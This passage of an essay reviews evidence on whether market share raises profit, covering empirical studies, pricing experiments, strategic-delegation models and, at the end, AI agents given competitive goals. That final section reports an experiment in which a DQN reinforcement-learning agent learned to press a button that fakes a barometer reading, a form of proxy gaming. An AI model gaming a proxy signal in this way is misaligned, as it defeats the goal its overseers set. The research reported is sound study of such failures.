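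In the earlier worked example, ignoring quality added 0.4 to the slope, which biases the elasticity by about 0.57 (0.4 × 20/14) for the average business, with a share of 20 per cent and an ROI of 14 per cent. An average bias less than a quarter as large across the 89 studies could produce the pooled average even if share had no effect. The worked example is invented, and some of the newer studies control for hidden factors, so the real bias may well be smaller, but the pooled average is low enough that a moderate bias matters.

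### Measuring the mechanisms

Bhattacharya and colleagues reasoned that if market share raises profit through market power, perceived quality or efficiency, a firm that gains share should later score higher on at least one of these, and the higher score should go with higher profit. They followed 244 listed American companies in 126 industries from 2000 to 2013, for a total of 3,058 yearly observations. The firms were mostly large and old, with an average age of 45 years and average assets of almost $14 billion. Their average market share was just under 7 per cent.

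They defined each firm's market by comparing the business descriptions that American companies must publish in their annual reports. A firm's competitors were the companies with the most similar descriptions, up to 50. This avoids the PIMS problem of managers drawing the market boundary on a questionnaire, but they still had to treat each company as if it competed in a single market.

Bhattacharya and colleagues measured profit as net income and controlled for total assets, advertising, research spending, market growth and all permanent differences between firms. They guarded against reverse causation by using each year's share to predict the following year's profit. The elasticity was 0.137, very close to the 2018 average.

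They measured perceived quality with consumers' ratings of each firm's brands, which is better than asking managers to rate their own products. To measure efficiency, they estimated the lowest operating expenses at which a firm in the industry could produce a given amount of sales, and scored each firm by how close it came to that minimum. To measure market power, they estimated how profit varied with costs in each industry and treated any profit above the expected level as a sign of market power.

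The effect through each mechanism is the product of two elasticities. A 1 per cent larger share went with 0.230 per cent more market power the next year, and 1 per cent more market power went with 0.302 per cent more profit. Their product is about 0.07, roughly half of the total elasticity of 0.137.

| Mechanism | Share to mechanism | Mechanism to profit | Part of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
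| Market power | 0.230 | 0.302 | 49% |
| Perceived quality | 0.141 | 0.274 | 26% |
| Efficiency | 0.024 (not significant) | 0.129 | 2% |
| Not explained | | | 23% |

The tiny figure for efficiency means that a larger share did not make the average firm more efficient, though efficient firms did earn more. This seems to contradict Henderson, who based his advice on falling costs. But the equations compared firms with the same total assets, which leaves out much of the benefit of being bigger. If the kettle maker wins 60,000 customers and builds a factory to serve them, its costs per kettle may fall, but the saving will show up as an effect of its size rather than its share. Even at the same size, a larger share did go with higher efficiency among service firms and young firms. The researchers had expected this for young firms.

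The large figure for market power is the weakest part of the study. A firm with a superior product or very able managers will also earn more than its costs would predict, so it will score high on "power" even if its customers could easily leave. The measure is also built from profit, and profitable firms tend to stay profitable, so this year's score was almost bound to predict next year's profit. The alternative measure used as a check, the profit margin relative to price, has the same problem. The study also found that share was worth more in industries where customers find it costly to switch suppliers. This is better evidence for market power, because Demsetz's efficient firm would earn its extra profit whether or not its customers could switch.

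Bhattacharya and colleagues also estimated the dollar value of market share. For the average maker of consumer products, a 1 per cent rise in share, from 6.80 to 6.87 per cent, was associated with about $1 million more profit a year later. For consumer services, the figure was $5.9 million. A gain of one full percentage point would be worth roughly 14 times as much. A company could compare these estimates with the price of a campaign, but the estimates are probably too high. For each type of firm, the researchers chose the measure of share that best predicted profit, and picking the best of several results tends to exaggerate the effect.

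### Revenue share and unit share

In a survey that Bendle and Bagga cite, 67 per cent of senior marketing managers called revenue share very useful, and 61 per cent said the same of unit share. But Bhattacharya and colleagues found that revenue share had an elasticity of 0.151 with the next year's profit, while the elasticity for unit share was 0.009, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

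A larger unit share was associated with slightly more market power and efficiency but lower perceived quality, which cancelled the gains. The researchers suggest that people treat a high price as a sign of quality, and that a product everyone owns seems less exclusive.

Another possible explanation is that revenue share predicts profit better than unit share because it partly measures product quality, which critics of PIMS proposed as the common cause of share and profit. Revenue share equals unit share times the firm's price relative to the market average. For the kettle maker, that is 20 × 50/40 = 25 per cent. If revenue share predicts profit and unit share does not, much of its predictive power must come from the relative price. A firm that can charge more than average usually sells something that customers like better.

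A revenue-share target is harder to meet by cutting prices than a unit-share target. When the kettle maker cut its price from $50 to $45, its unit share rose by 30 per cent but its revenue share rose by only 19 per cent, from 25 to 29.7 per cent. The cut also reduced profit by a third, so a manager could still meet a revenue-share target at the owner's expense.

Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend comparing a firm's revenue share with that of its largest competitors. The elasticity of profit with respect to share rose to 0.222 when they measured share relative to the market leader, and to 0.392 relative to the top three firms. But the equations with relative share explained 52 per cent of the variation in profit, against 59 per cent for the equation with ordinary share, so it isn't clear that relative share gives better forecasts.

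### When a larger share goes with lower profit

The study also looked at two kinds of firm that a larger share might harm. One was the niche firm, such as Louboutin, which specialises in expensive high-heeled shoes. It identified niche firms by the wording of their annual reports and by whether they had only one brand. The more strongly a firm focused on a niche, the less it gained from share, and when the focus was strong enough, a larger share went with lower profit. Most of the harm came through perceived quality. A niche firm usually grows by selling to people outside its niche, and its original customers may then value the brand less.

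The other kind of firm "buys" share. Bhattacharya and colleagues counted a firm as doing so in any year when its average price fell and its share rose, which happened in fewer than 7 per cent of cases. Share was worth significantly less to these firms. They showed less market power and lower efficiency, perhaps because a rush of orders disrupts production and delivery.

The researchers describe the effect of share as negative for these firms, but their main equation shows only that it was weaker. The elasticity was 0.036 lower than the baseline of 0.058, so it may have stayed slightly above zero for some of the firms. But the researchers' definition also includes firms that cut prices because their costs had fallen, as Demsetz's efficient firm would. Such firms should do well, so the result for firms that simply discount may be worse than the average.

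### How much of the common-cause objection remains

Bhattacharya and colleagues compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent hidden advantages but not temporary ones. A talented manager who arrives this year and stays may raise both this year's share and next year's profit, and using the earlier share to predict the later profit doesn't solve that problem. The time lag doesn't completely exclude reverse causation either, because good fortune that funds a successful campaign to gain share one year can last into the next and raise profit then too.

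To deal with these problems, the researchers added a statistical correction called a Gaussian copula. It uses the shape of market share's distribution to construct an extra variable, which stands in for hidden influences on both share and profit. The correction is convenient because it doesn't require a flood or other outside event, but it works only if share doesn't follow a bell curve, the hidden influences do, and the two are linked in a particular way. Nobody can check the last two conditions, because the hidden influences can't be observed. The extra variable was statistically significant, a sign that some hidden influence was present. With the correction, the elasticity rose from 0.137 to 0.159, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

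They also looked at industries in which a bankrupt firm had closed, and still found the relationship between share and profit. The surviving firms gained customers without necessarily improving, but they may also have been able to raise their prices, as in the example of the flooded factory.

The same doubt applies to the results for the mechanisms. When a firm launches a better product, its share may rise within months and its reputation a year later. The study would record this as share improving perceived quality, because its equation for quality left out the previous year's quality rating. The study makes it unlikely that permanent differences between firms explain the whole relationship, but temporary ones could still explain a good part of it.

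Researchers can measure a possible common cause of share and profitability and see what it does. *Marketing with (or without) research and development* used 18 years of data to track firms' market share and return on assets after they spent money on each activity. Marketing raised share quickly, but the effect faded. Research and development raised both share and profitability, slowly but steadily. Marketing did raise profit for firms with little market power and low efficiency. Still, how a firm gains share seems to affect how much profit comes with it, as it would if share were largely a by-product of doing other things well. A paper by Morgan Stanley (2025) takes a similar view, listing both market share and attractive profitability as outcomes of a competitive advantage.

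### Larger firms and less satisfied customers

Rego, Morgan and Fornell (2013), in *Reexamining the Market Share–Customer Satisfaction Relationship*, found that in American consumer markets a larger share strongly predicted lower customer satisfaction later, while satisfaction generally did not predict later share. If large shares came mainly from better products, one might expect the customers of large firms to be more satisfied.

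Their explanation is that customers want different things. A kettle maker with 5 per cent of the market can design its product for people who make a lot of tea. To reach 30 per cent, it also has to attract people who want a cheap kettle, a quiet one or one that matches the toaster, and a single design will suit many of them only moderately well. In line with this, satisfaction declined less for firms that sold more brands.

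Rego and colleagues found that satisfaction did predict share when they compared a firm with its nearest rival in markets where switching was easy. Customers who can switch easily will do so if a competitor pleases them more, but you can't tell from a firm's satisfaction score alone whether a competitor does.

This finding seems to conflict with an earlier one, from two of the same researchers, that share improves perceived quality. Both could be true, because a popular brand may have an excellent reputation while a growing number of its customers find that the product doesn't quite suit them. If customer relationships are worth as much as Edeling and Himme estimate, a company that pursues share could be weakening a more valuable asset by lowering customer satisfaction, and the damage might not appear in its profits for some years.

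### Whether digital technology has weakened the link

Sklenarz, Edeling and colleagues (2024), in *Does bigger still mean better?*, analyzed 6,389 yearly observations of 824 American firms over 25 years. They measured how digital each firm was by searching its financial statements for words from a dictionary they had compiled. The more digital the firm, the less its profitability rose with its market share.

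Wolf (2024), in *The more, the better?*, gives some of the researchers' reasons for the weakening: automation can replace what firms used to learn by producing in volume, customers can compare prices online, and small companies can reach customers worldwide through e-commerce platforms. Himme notes in *Decoding the Digital Shift* that the weakening was smaller for firms that sell to consumers. Himme adds that platforms connecting two groups of users, such as buyers and sellers, do not automatically profit from size, because people can use several at once.

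*Did digital kill the market share stars?* (Gambrill, 2024) reports profit figures from the same project that support the theory less clearly. In 2018, large, highly digital firms earned 6 to 7 per cent on average and small ones lost 5 per cent, a gap of 11 to 12 points. Among less digital firms, large ones earned 5 per cent and small ones lost 10, a gap of 15 points. The smaller gap among highly digital firms fits the theory, but in 2010 that gap was only one or two points. If digital technology were steadily removing the advantage of a large share, the gap should not have widened so much by 2018.

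By contrast, the OECD's *Scale, market power and competition in a digital world* found that larger firms charge higher mark-ups over their costs, and that this relationship has strengthened over time, most of all in industries that rely heavily on digital technology. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because size is not the same as market share and a high mark-up doesn't guarantee a high return. But together they make it risky to assume that market share has stopped mattering in digital markets.

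### When to use share as a metric

Bendle and Bagga suggest that managers first ask whether market share is the company's ultimate objective. If it is, they advise choosing another one, because shareholders gain nothing from share unless it eventually produces profit. Managers should then ask whether they are using share as a proxy for size. If they are, the company should measure its sales volume instead, which is easier to calculate and more closely related to economies of scale. Share can stay high even as the market shrinks, as it did for Apple's iPod while smartphones were destroying the market for music players.

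Market share may be worth tracking if it stands in for power, meaning that retailers or suppliers would treat the company better if it were larger relative to its competitors. The same is true if customers benefit when others buy the same product, as they do with a social network. A company should not rely on share as a key metric unless it has one of these reasons or another theoretical one, and even then it should test whether share drives profit in its own market or is merely correlated with it.

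The kettle maker would get a mixed answer. A kettle doesn't become more useful when more people own the same model, but a chain of shops might give a leading brand better shelf space. The company would then have to carry out the test, which researchers have found difficult for fifty years.

Unlike the researchers, a single company can experiment. Bendle and Bagga recommend randomised trials for judging social-media campaigns, and the same method could work here. The kettle maker could run a promotion in randomly chosen towns and compare profits there with profits elsewhere, during the promotion and for a year or two afterwards. The trial would show whether customers won through that promotion are worth what they cost, though not what market share is worth in general.

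## People and firms told to pursue market share

The surveys recorded each business's market share, but not what its managers were trying to achieve. A business can hold a large share without aiming for one, for instance because it makes the best kettle. Other researchers have studied the goal itself, comparing people and firms that set out to beat their competitors with others that set out to make money. This evidence is more useful to an owner deciding what to ask of a manager.

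### A choice between two prices

*Competitor Orientation* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1996) reports the best-known experiments on this question. The 1,016 subjects were mostly MBA students, nearly all with work experience. Each played a marketing manager choosing the price of a new product for a company called Big Guys. A low price would earn the company $40 million over five years and a high price $80 million, both in today's money.

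Some subjects saw only these two figures. Others also saw what each price would do to the profit of Big Guys' main competitor.

| Version | Competitor's profit if price is low | Competitor's profit if price is high | Subjects who chose the low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | not shown | not shown | 14% |
| "Harm" | −$100 million | $40 million | 34% |
| "Beat" | $20 million | $160 million | 60% |

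Big Guys' own profits were the same in every version. In the "beat" version, a low price was the only way to finish ahead of the competitor, and most subjects gave up half of their company's profit to do so. When six economics and finance professors looked at the "harm" and "beat" versions, all of them said that the high price maximised profit. (The three percentages come from 264 of the subjects. The rest took part in variations on the experiment.)

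Nobody had told these subjects to gain market share or beat anyone, but seeing the competitor's profit changed what many of them tried to do. Of the 107 who mentioned competitors when explaining their decision, 83 per cent had chosen the less profitable option. One, who had worked for an international consulting firm, wrote, "I would definitely pay to harm my competitors."

A much older experiment, which Armstrong and Collopy describe, found the same tendency in a simpler game. In 1959 Alvin Scodel and colleagues had pairs of people repeatedly choose black or red. If both chose black, each got three points. If only one chose red, that player got three points and the other got one. If both chose red, neither got anything. Choosing red never earned a player more than black would have, but it was the only way to outscore the other player. Even so, in 20 of the 22 pairs, the players both chose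 red more often than they both chose black.

Business education did not seem to help. Among subjects at one American business school who saw a competitor's profits, 38 per cent of those just starting the programme chose the less profitable option, compared with 55 per cent of those who had taken courses in strategic planning. Students who choose such courses may be more competitive to begin with, so the courses may not have caused the difference. But Armstrong and Collopy also gave some subjects an article recommending the experience-curve strategy, which was Henderson's main argument for pursuing share. Of these, 59 per cent chose the less profitable option, compared with 45 per cent of a control group. A neutral description of the experience curve made no difference in one test and a small difference in another.

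### Whether the subjects were thinking ahead

According to *Competitor-oriented Objectives* (Armstrong and Green, 2007), a reviewer for an academic journal objected that the subjects were being shrewd, since a competitor that loses $100 million may leave the market, and Big Guys could then raise its price. The original researchers ran further experiments to answer this and similar objections.

The results from the "beat" version count against the idea that subjects chose the low price to drive the competitor out. In that version, the competitor makes a profit of $20 million even when Big Guys charges the low price, so it has no obvious reason to leave. If subjects were trying to drive it out, fewer of them should have chosen the low price than in the "harm" version, but more did.

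Armstrong and Collopy also extended the forecasts from five years to 20, which leaves much less time afterwards to recover any profit given up. Of the subjects with no information about the competitor, 12 per cent chose the low price, compared with 45 per cent in the "harm" version and 30 per cent in the "beat" version. The "beat" figure was half the original 60 per cent, and the researchers had no explanation for the drop. Some subjects in the five-year version may have been thinking about later profits, but then the "harm" figure should also have fallen, and it rose from 34 to 45 per cent. Each group had only about 40 people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a sizeable minority gave up profit even over 20 years.

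In another variation, the pricing decisions had already been made, so subjects could not favour a low price in the hope of future profit. They had to promote one of two managers who had worked in comparable regions for the same five years. One had charged a high price and made more profit, while the other had charged a low price, made less profit and done better against the local competitor. All the competitors were still in business. Forty per cent of subjects promoted the less profitable manager when the profits matched those in the "harm" version, and 51 per cent did so when they matched those in the "beat" version.

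This variation is less convincing than it looks, because comparing a manager with competitors can be a sensible way to judge ability. If everyone in a region is losing money, a manager who makes a small profit there may be very good. Subjects were told that the regions were comparable, but some may have taken the competitor's losses as a sign of a difficult market.

Arnett and Hunt (2002), in *Competitive Irrationality*, repeated the experiment with 365 MBA and executive-MBA students who had at least three years of business experience. They asked the students to imagine that they owned the company and to choose among four prices instead of two, with profit rising at each step. Armstrong and Green report that 56 per cent still gave up profit to harm the competitor. So carelessness with an owner's money does not fully explain the earlier result, though the money in both experiments was imaginary.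 Arnett and Hunt also found that people with a strong sense of moral duty were less likely to make this choice, so two managers with the same instructions may behave differently.

### Changing the instruction

The price experiments show that many people care about beating a competitor even when no one tells them to. To learn how an owner's instructions affect behavior, researchers have to vary what they tell players, as Morton Deutsch did around 1960 in a game where two trucking companies had to share a road. Armstrong and Green report that both companies earned less when Deutsch told the players to beat their opponents than when he told them to do the best they could for themselves.

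A 2001 experiment by Keil and colleagues, which the same review describes, is closer to an ordinary business. Its 54 subjects worked for multinational companies, and each set the price of one product. They thought classmates were setting the prices of the competing products, but a computer program was. Some were told to maximise profit, and the others to "do the best you can". The second group priced aggressively to gain market share, and earned less. People may therefore pursue market share when an owner gives them a vague goal, even if the owner never mentions market share.

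People told to maximise profit may still try to beat their competitors. In a pricing game by David Griffith and Roland Rust, each of three players could earn $20 if they all charged $1.50. The researchers told the players to maximise profit and based part of their pay on it. The players instead charged close to $1.36, the price that would put them furthest ahead of the others, and when all three were human they earned an average of $7.19. Ordinary competition explains some of the shortfall, since each player could win customers by undercutting the other two. But charging so close to $1.36 suggests that they also cared about winning.

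The information people receive also affects how they set prices. Charles Abramson and colleagues had executive-MBA students run competing health-insurance firms and told them to maximise profit. The students set lower prices when they could see their competitors' profits, and lower prices still when they could also see market shares. An owner who asks for profit but sends the manager a weekly report on market share may weaken the instruction.

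Armstrong and Green reviewed these and other studies and concluded that competitor-oriented goals are harmful. Armstrong had co-written several of the studies, so the review isn't neutral. It also relies partly on weak evidence. One study used a management game with only four simulated industries. Firms in the most competitive industry ended up worth $21.7 million on average, compared with $32 million to $34 million in the others. But the players filled in the questionnaire about their attitudes only two weeks before the end of the game, when those who were losing may already have become more aggressive.

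Several other studies in the review used a questionnaire that mostly measures how closely a company watches its competitors, which is different from trying to beat them. Armstrong told Knowledge at Wharton that companies should pay attention to competitors, who may be doing things worth copying, but should make profit their objective.

### Planning with the growth-share matrix

An owner can also encourage managers to favour market share through planning tools. BCG's growth-share matrix, for example, directs money towards high-share "stars" and away from low-share "dogs". *Effects of portfolio planning methods on decision making* (Armstrong and Brodie, 1994) tested whether the matrix would lead people to make a bad investment.

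The 1,015 subjects were students and middle managers in six countries. Each had to choose one of two projects for a company whose stated goal was to maximise profit. An investment of $1.5 million in a dog would save $500,000 a year for ten years, or $5 million in total. An investment of $1.8 million in a star would bring in $400,000 in the first year, $300,000 in the second and $100,000 in each of the next eight. These returns total $1.5 million, less than the project's cost, so the subjects needed no financial training to see that it would lose money.

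Even so, 44.7 per cent of the control group chose the star. Many of them said they were backing the company's better product. Among subjects who had received a textbook description of the matrix, 63.5 per cent chose the star.

The subjects' notes show a much larger gap. Of those who used the matrix in their analysis, 86.8 per cent chose the star, compared with 15.3 per cent of those who based their decision on profits. But the subjects chose their own method, and people who already liked the star may have been drawn to the matrix. The difference of 19 percentage points between the randomly assigned groups is a better measure of the harm the matrix did.

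In a smaller experiment, Armstrong and Brodie gave some subjects both the matrix and a method for calculating profitability. They did about as badly as subjects who had only the matrix, with 60 per cent choosing the star against 62 per cent. The result is only suggestive, with about 40 people in each group, but it gives an owner reason to doubt that adding a profit calculation to a share-based plan will correct it.

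The study's main weakness is that the researchers had made the star a bad investment, so the matrix could only do harm. In many real decisions, the matrix and a profit calculation would lead to the same choice. Robin Wensley, who had earlier criticised the use of PIMS, called the study flawed. Armstrong and Brodie (2004) agreed with him in their rejoinder, *Portfolio Planning Methods*. In *Making tough decisions competently*, de Villiers, Woodside and Marshall (2016) also criticised the design of earlier experiments and tried to improve on it. They tested 150 people, some alone and some in groups of four, and again found that methods of this kind led to poor decisions.

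### Twenty large companies

Laboratory subjects lose no real money and make each decision in a few minutes. Evidence on the goals of real companies is much harder to find, because few companies state their goals clearly. Between 1948 and 1951, the economist Robert Lanzillotti interviewed officials at 20 of the largest American industrial companies, spending about a week at each, to find out how they set prices. A second round of interviews in 1956 and 1957 suggested that the companies' goals had changed little.

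Armstrong and Collopy later scored each company's goals from 1 (only a high profit) to 11 (only a larger market share). They compared the scores with each company's after-tax ROI in five nine-year periods from 1938 to 1982. The correlation was negative in every period, ranging from −0.37 to −0.54, so companies that cared more about market share tended to earn lower returns. All four companies with only a profit goal survived until 1994, while four of the six with only a share goal failed or were sold after doing badly.

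Most experts expected a different result. When Armstrong and Collopy described such a study to 108 marketing academics and managers, 52 per cent predicted that the companies pursuing share would earn more, and 26 per cent that they would earn less.

Twenty companies are a tiny sample, and the difference in survival could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The comparison also left out the companies with mixed goals, two of which, Johns Manville and International Harvester, also got into serious trouble. The companies were scored decades after the interviews, and Armstrong was one of the two scorers. The other scorer used a copy of Lanzillotti's article without the figures on profits and market share, and their scores agreed closely.

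A more serious problem is that the companies were in different industries. The four that wanted only profit were DuPont, General Electric, Union Carbide and Alcoa. The six that wanted only market share included a grocer, a meat packer, a can maker and a steelmaker. If chemicals were a more profitable business than groceries, the correlation could appear even if the companies' goals had no effect on their profits.

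Armstrong and Collopy measured ROI without adjusting for industry, and wrote that they could not think of another factor that explained the results. They checked whether companies had turned to market share because they were doing badly in the 1950s. The correlation was strongest from 1938 to 1946, before the interviews, which makes that explanation less likely. But a lasting difference between industries would also produce a correlation in those years.

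Their table allows a few comparisons within an industry, and the results are mixed. National Steel, which scored 11, earned at least as much as US Steel, which scored 6, in the first four of the five periods, and less in the last. The grocer A&P, which scored 11, earned more than Kroger, which scored 8, in two of the five. In oil, Standard Oil of New Jersey, which scored 6, earned more than Gulf, which scored 10, in four of the five. These pairs are too few to be conclusive, but they support the theory much less strongly than the overall correlation does.

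Franke, Armstrong and Vaclavik later followed the same companies to 1997 and again found only negative correlations, according to Armstrong and Green. But following the same 20 companies for longer doesn't remove the differences between their industries. Another study in the review is more helpful. In 2001 Rodney Shrader examined 176 entries into foreign markets by 70 young American technology firms. He used each firm's IPO documents to judge whether it aimed to lead its industry or to be a minor player. The more ambitious firms earned lower profits in their new markets, after he controlled for their size, age and growth. But his profit figures covered only three years in each market, and a firm that wants to lead may accept losses for longer.

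### Companies that gave up share and companies that gained it

Other field studies measure changes in market share, so the managers' intentions have to be inferred. Anterasian and Graham (1989), in *When it's good management to sacrifice market share*, studied 42 businesses in eight manufacturing industries that went through a boom and a slump between 1974 and 1977. According to Armstrong and Green's summary, businesses that kept their sales steady, and so lost share during the boom, earned higher profits in the slump.

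Suppose the kettle maker's factory can make 200,000 kettles a year, and demand in its market jumps from 1 million kettles to 1.3 million. If it still makes 200,000, its unit share falls from 20 to about 15 per cent, although it sells as many kettles as before. A manager with a target of 20 per cent would have to add capacity for another 60,000 just before the slump.

Anterasian and Graham also simulated competing firms and found that a market-share goal produced lower profits than a goal of stability when the market went through cycles. In a later article in MIT Sloan Management Review, they and a colleague accepted that a share goal does less harm where demand is steady. Soft-drink sales change little from year to year, so for Pepsi a share goal is much the same as a revenue goal. Boeing's market is volatile enough that the company could gain share while its sales were falling.

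The American beer industry was a useful test of buying market share because the large brewers' shares changed a great deal in the 1970s. *Sources of Superior Performance* (Montgomery and Wernerfelt, 1991) compared those changes with changes in the brewers' value between 1969 and 1979 and found no correlation. Armstrong and Collopy quote a stronger claim from the same article, that share gains were associated with the destruction of value. The lack of correlation is a more cautious finding, but it still counts against spending money to gain share.

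Montgomery and Wernerfelt thought that whether gaining share pays depends on conditions in the industry, and that share may cost too much unless one firm has acquired a real advantage over the others. This fits Rumelt and Wensley's argument that firms compete for share until it costs as much as it is worth. The values of the leading brewers also tended to rise and fall together. This may have come from excessive competition that hurt them all, though economists often take such a pattern as a sign of collusion.

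### Paying a manager to be aggressive

In the experiment with Big Guys, the competitor's profit at each price was fixed in advance. In a real market, a competitor may produce less if it expects Big Guys to be aggressive. An owner might then earn more by hiring a manager who cares about something other than profit. Economists call this strategic delegation, and it is the best theoretical argument for rewarding market share.

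The idea goes back to Thomas Schelling, who pointed out in 1960 that a country can make a threat believable by handing the decision to a military commander whose motives are known. John Vickers applied it to companies in 1985. Suppose a firm is considering entering a monopolist's market. It will stay out if it expects a price war. A manager who cares only about profit would not start one, because sharing the market costs less than fighting. A manager who is known to care about market share might well fight, so the newcomer stays away and the monopolist's owner keeps the monopoly profit.

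Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, developed the argument for firms that are already competing. They used the Cournot model, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on the total. Take two firms that make identical products at a cost of $10 per unit, and suppose that:

Price = 100 − total output

If the firms produce *q*₁ and *q*₂, firm 1 earns 90 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ on each unit, so its profit is *q*₁ × (90 − *q*₁ − *q*₂). This is highest when:

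*q*₁ = (90 − *q*₂)/2

Firm 1 therefore produces one unit less for every two extra units it expects from firm 2, and firm 2 responds to firm 1 in the same way. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 30 units, the price is $40, and each firm earns $900.

Now suppose that firm 1's owner bases the manager's pay on profit plus a bonus of *b* dollars for each unit sold. (The pay can be a small fraction of this total, and the owner can lower the basic salary to compensate, so the bonus itself need not cost anything.) The manager now chooses:

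*q*₁ = (90 + *b* − *q*₂)/2

Firm 2 knows about the bonus and expects firm 1 to produce more, so it produces less. Solving the two equations together gives *q*₁ = 30 + 2*b*/3 and *q*₂ = 30 − *b*/3. The result depends on the size of the bonus:

| Bonus per unit | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's share | Price | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 50% | $40.00 | $900.00 |
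| $22.50 | 45 | 22.5 | 67% | $32.50 | $1,012.50 |
| $45.00 | 60 | 15 | 80% | $25.00 | $900.00 |
| $90.00 | 90 | 0 | 100% | $10.00 | $0.00 |

The best bonus is $22.50, which raises firm 1's share to two-thirds and its profit to $1,012.50. In this case, rewarding a manager for volume makes the owner richer because the other firm responds by producing less.

The other owner can also pay a bonus. If both choose the best bonus given what the other is doing, each pays $18 per unit. Each firm then makes 36 units, the price falls to $28, and each earns only $648. Only the customers gain, and both firms would earn more if neither paid a bonus. But a firm that dropped its bonus while the other kept one would earn $576, so each owner has a reason to keep paying.

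*Strategic incentives for market share* (Ritz, 2005) examines bonuses for market share instead of volume. In the example, if only one owner uses a share bonus, that owner's firm makes 45 units and earns $1,012.50, the same as with the best volume bonus. If both owners use share bonuses, they do less damage to each other than with volume bonuses. A manager with a share bonus cuts output less when the other firm expands, so the other owner gains less from being aggressive and chooses a smaller bonus. Each firm would make about 34.8 units and earn about $710, still well below the $900 that each would earn if both managers maximised profit.

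This theory could explain why sensible owners have tied pay to market share. Ritz quotes General Motors' and Ford's 2004 reports to shareholders, which both listed market share among the measures that determined executives' bonuses. The theory could also explain why the results were poor, since both companies used this kind of incentive. But the companies did not say in these reports that their boards wanted to influence competitors. The boards may just have believed, as many managers did, that a larger share would bring higher profits. Bloomfield noted in a University of Chicago dissertation that there was no evidence that firms use revenue-based pay to influence competitors.

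### What the bonus needs in order to work

The bonus raises profit only if the other firm knows about it. If firm 1 pays the $22.50 bonus in secret, firm 2 will keep making 30 units. Firm 1's manager will make 41.25, the price will drop to $28.75, and firm 1's profit will fall to about $773, less than it would have earned with no bonus. Large American companies publish their executives' pay arrangements, so competitors can see them, but a target that an owner gives a manager privately can't influence a competitor.

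Firm 2 also has to believe that firm 1's owner will stick to the bonus. Once firm 2 has cut its output to 22.5 units, firm 1's owner could raise profit to about $1,139 by canceling the bonus and making only 33.75 units. If firm 2 suspects this will happen, it won't cut its output. Ritz notes that later theory and experiments found some cases in which even hidden contracts can influence competitors, but that the owner's inability to renegotiate remains crucial.

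As the table shows, too large a bonus is no better than none. At $45 per unit, firm 1 has 80 per cent of the market and earns the same $900 as it would without a bonus. At $90, it has the whole market and earns nothing. The theory therefore does not support telling a manager simply to maximise market share. An owner has to know how demand, costs and the other firm's output respond in order to find the right bonus, and then has to get the manager to balance sales and profits in exactly the right proportion. Brady (2025), in *Sales or Profits*, accepts that combining the two goals works in theory but considers it difficult in practice.

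The result can also change when firms produce in two periods instead of one, as in Mujumdar and Pal's *Strategic Managerial Incentives in a Two Period Cournot Duopoly*. If costs stay the same or fall moderately, one possible outcome is that one owner asks for profit and the other for sales revenue. The profit-seeking firm then leads, the other follows, and the leader may earn more.

The advice can also reverse when firms compete by setting prices. In the Cournot model, where firms choose quantities, a firm that expects its competitor to produce more will produce less. But a firm that expects its competitor to cut prices will usually cut its own. Fershtman and Judd found that owners whose firms sell differentiated products and compete on price should make their managers less eager to sell. Sklivas (1987) found that the incentives owners choose make competition fiercer when firms choose quantities,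 but bring it closer to collusion when they choose prices.

For example, suppose two firms sell similar but not identical kettles, which cost $10 each to make, and the number each firm sells is 100 − 2 × its own price + the other firm's price. If both managers maximise profit, each firm charges $40, sells 60 kettles and earns $1,800. If firm 1's owner pays its manager a bonus of $15 per kettle sold, the manager charges $32 and the other firm cuts its price to $38. Firm 1's share rises from 50 to 57 per cent, but its profit falls to $1,628. If the owner instead deducts $3.75 from the manager's pay for every kettle sold, the manager charges $42 and the other firm raises its price to $40.50. Firm 1's share falls to 48 per cent, and its profit rises slightly to $1,808.

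An owner therefore needs to know which kind of competition the firm faces, and this isn't always obvious. Carmakers decide years in advance how many cars their factories can build, and Ritz uses this to justify applying the Cournot model to them. But they can change their discounts at any time. In June 2005 General Motors' discounts in the United States averaged $7,032 per vehicle, and Toyota's averaged $4,022. If firms compete mainly through such discounts, a bonus for market share is likely to lower profits even when only one firm pays it.

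## AI agents given competitive goals

Many of the people in the pricing experiments could see which option made more money but chose the other to beat a competitor. An artificial agent can give up profit simply because it has learned to produce something that is only correlated with success. A 2020 experiment showed this in a toy problem. More recent studies have trained language models to compete for customers or put them in charge of simulated businesses, but mostly gave them goals other than market share.

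### A dog and a barometer

Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether standard learning algorithms are prone to causal Goodhart. In the task, a dog in Scotland must decide whether to wear a coat on its walk. High air pressure brings sunshine in the next period 90 per cent of the time, and low pressure brings rain just as often. The dog can't observe the pressure, but it can see a barometer that reads high or low and is right 90 per cent of the time. It can also press a button that sets the barometer to high without affecting the pressure or the weather.

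The dog earns 8 points for a walk in the sun without a coat and 4 for a walk in the rain with one. It loses 8 if it dresses wrongly for the weather. It also loses one point for each period it spends indoors, either waiting or pressing the button. The dog gets no points for a high reading.

In the simplest version, the pressure in each period is equally likely to be high or low. After a genuine high reading the sun shines 82 per cent of the time, so a walk without a coat earns 5.1 points on average (0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8). After a button press, a high reading carries no information about the pressure. The chance of sun is then 50 per cent, and the same walk earns nothing on average. Ignoring a small discount for delay, these are the dog's options when the barometer reads low:

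| What the dog does at a low reading | Average points |
|---|---|
| Waits for a high reading, then goes out without a coat | 3.1 |
| Goes out at once with a coat | 1.8 |
| Presses the button, then goes out without a coat | −1.0 |

Ashton tried two kinds of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards. DQN estimates how much each action is worth in each situation, while A2C gradually improves its current strategy. With the pressure hidden, A2C learned to wait in all ten training runs and averaged 4.15 points per walk. DQN learned to press the button in all ten and averaged 2.05, although it had five times as much practice. When the dog could see the pressure, DQN found the best strategy every time, so it had failed because the pressure was hidden.

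In a second version, the pressure usually stayed the same from one period to the next, so the current weather was also a useful clue. DQN again pressed the button in all ten runs, though in two it also took some account of the weather.

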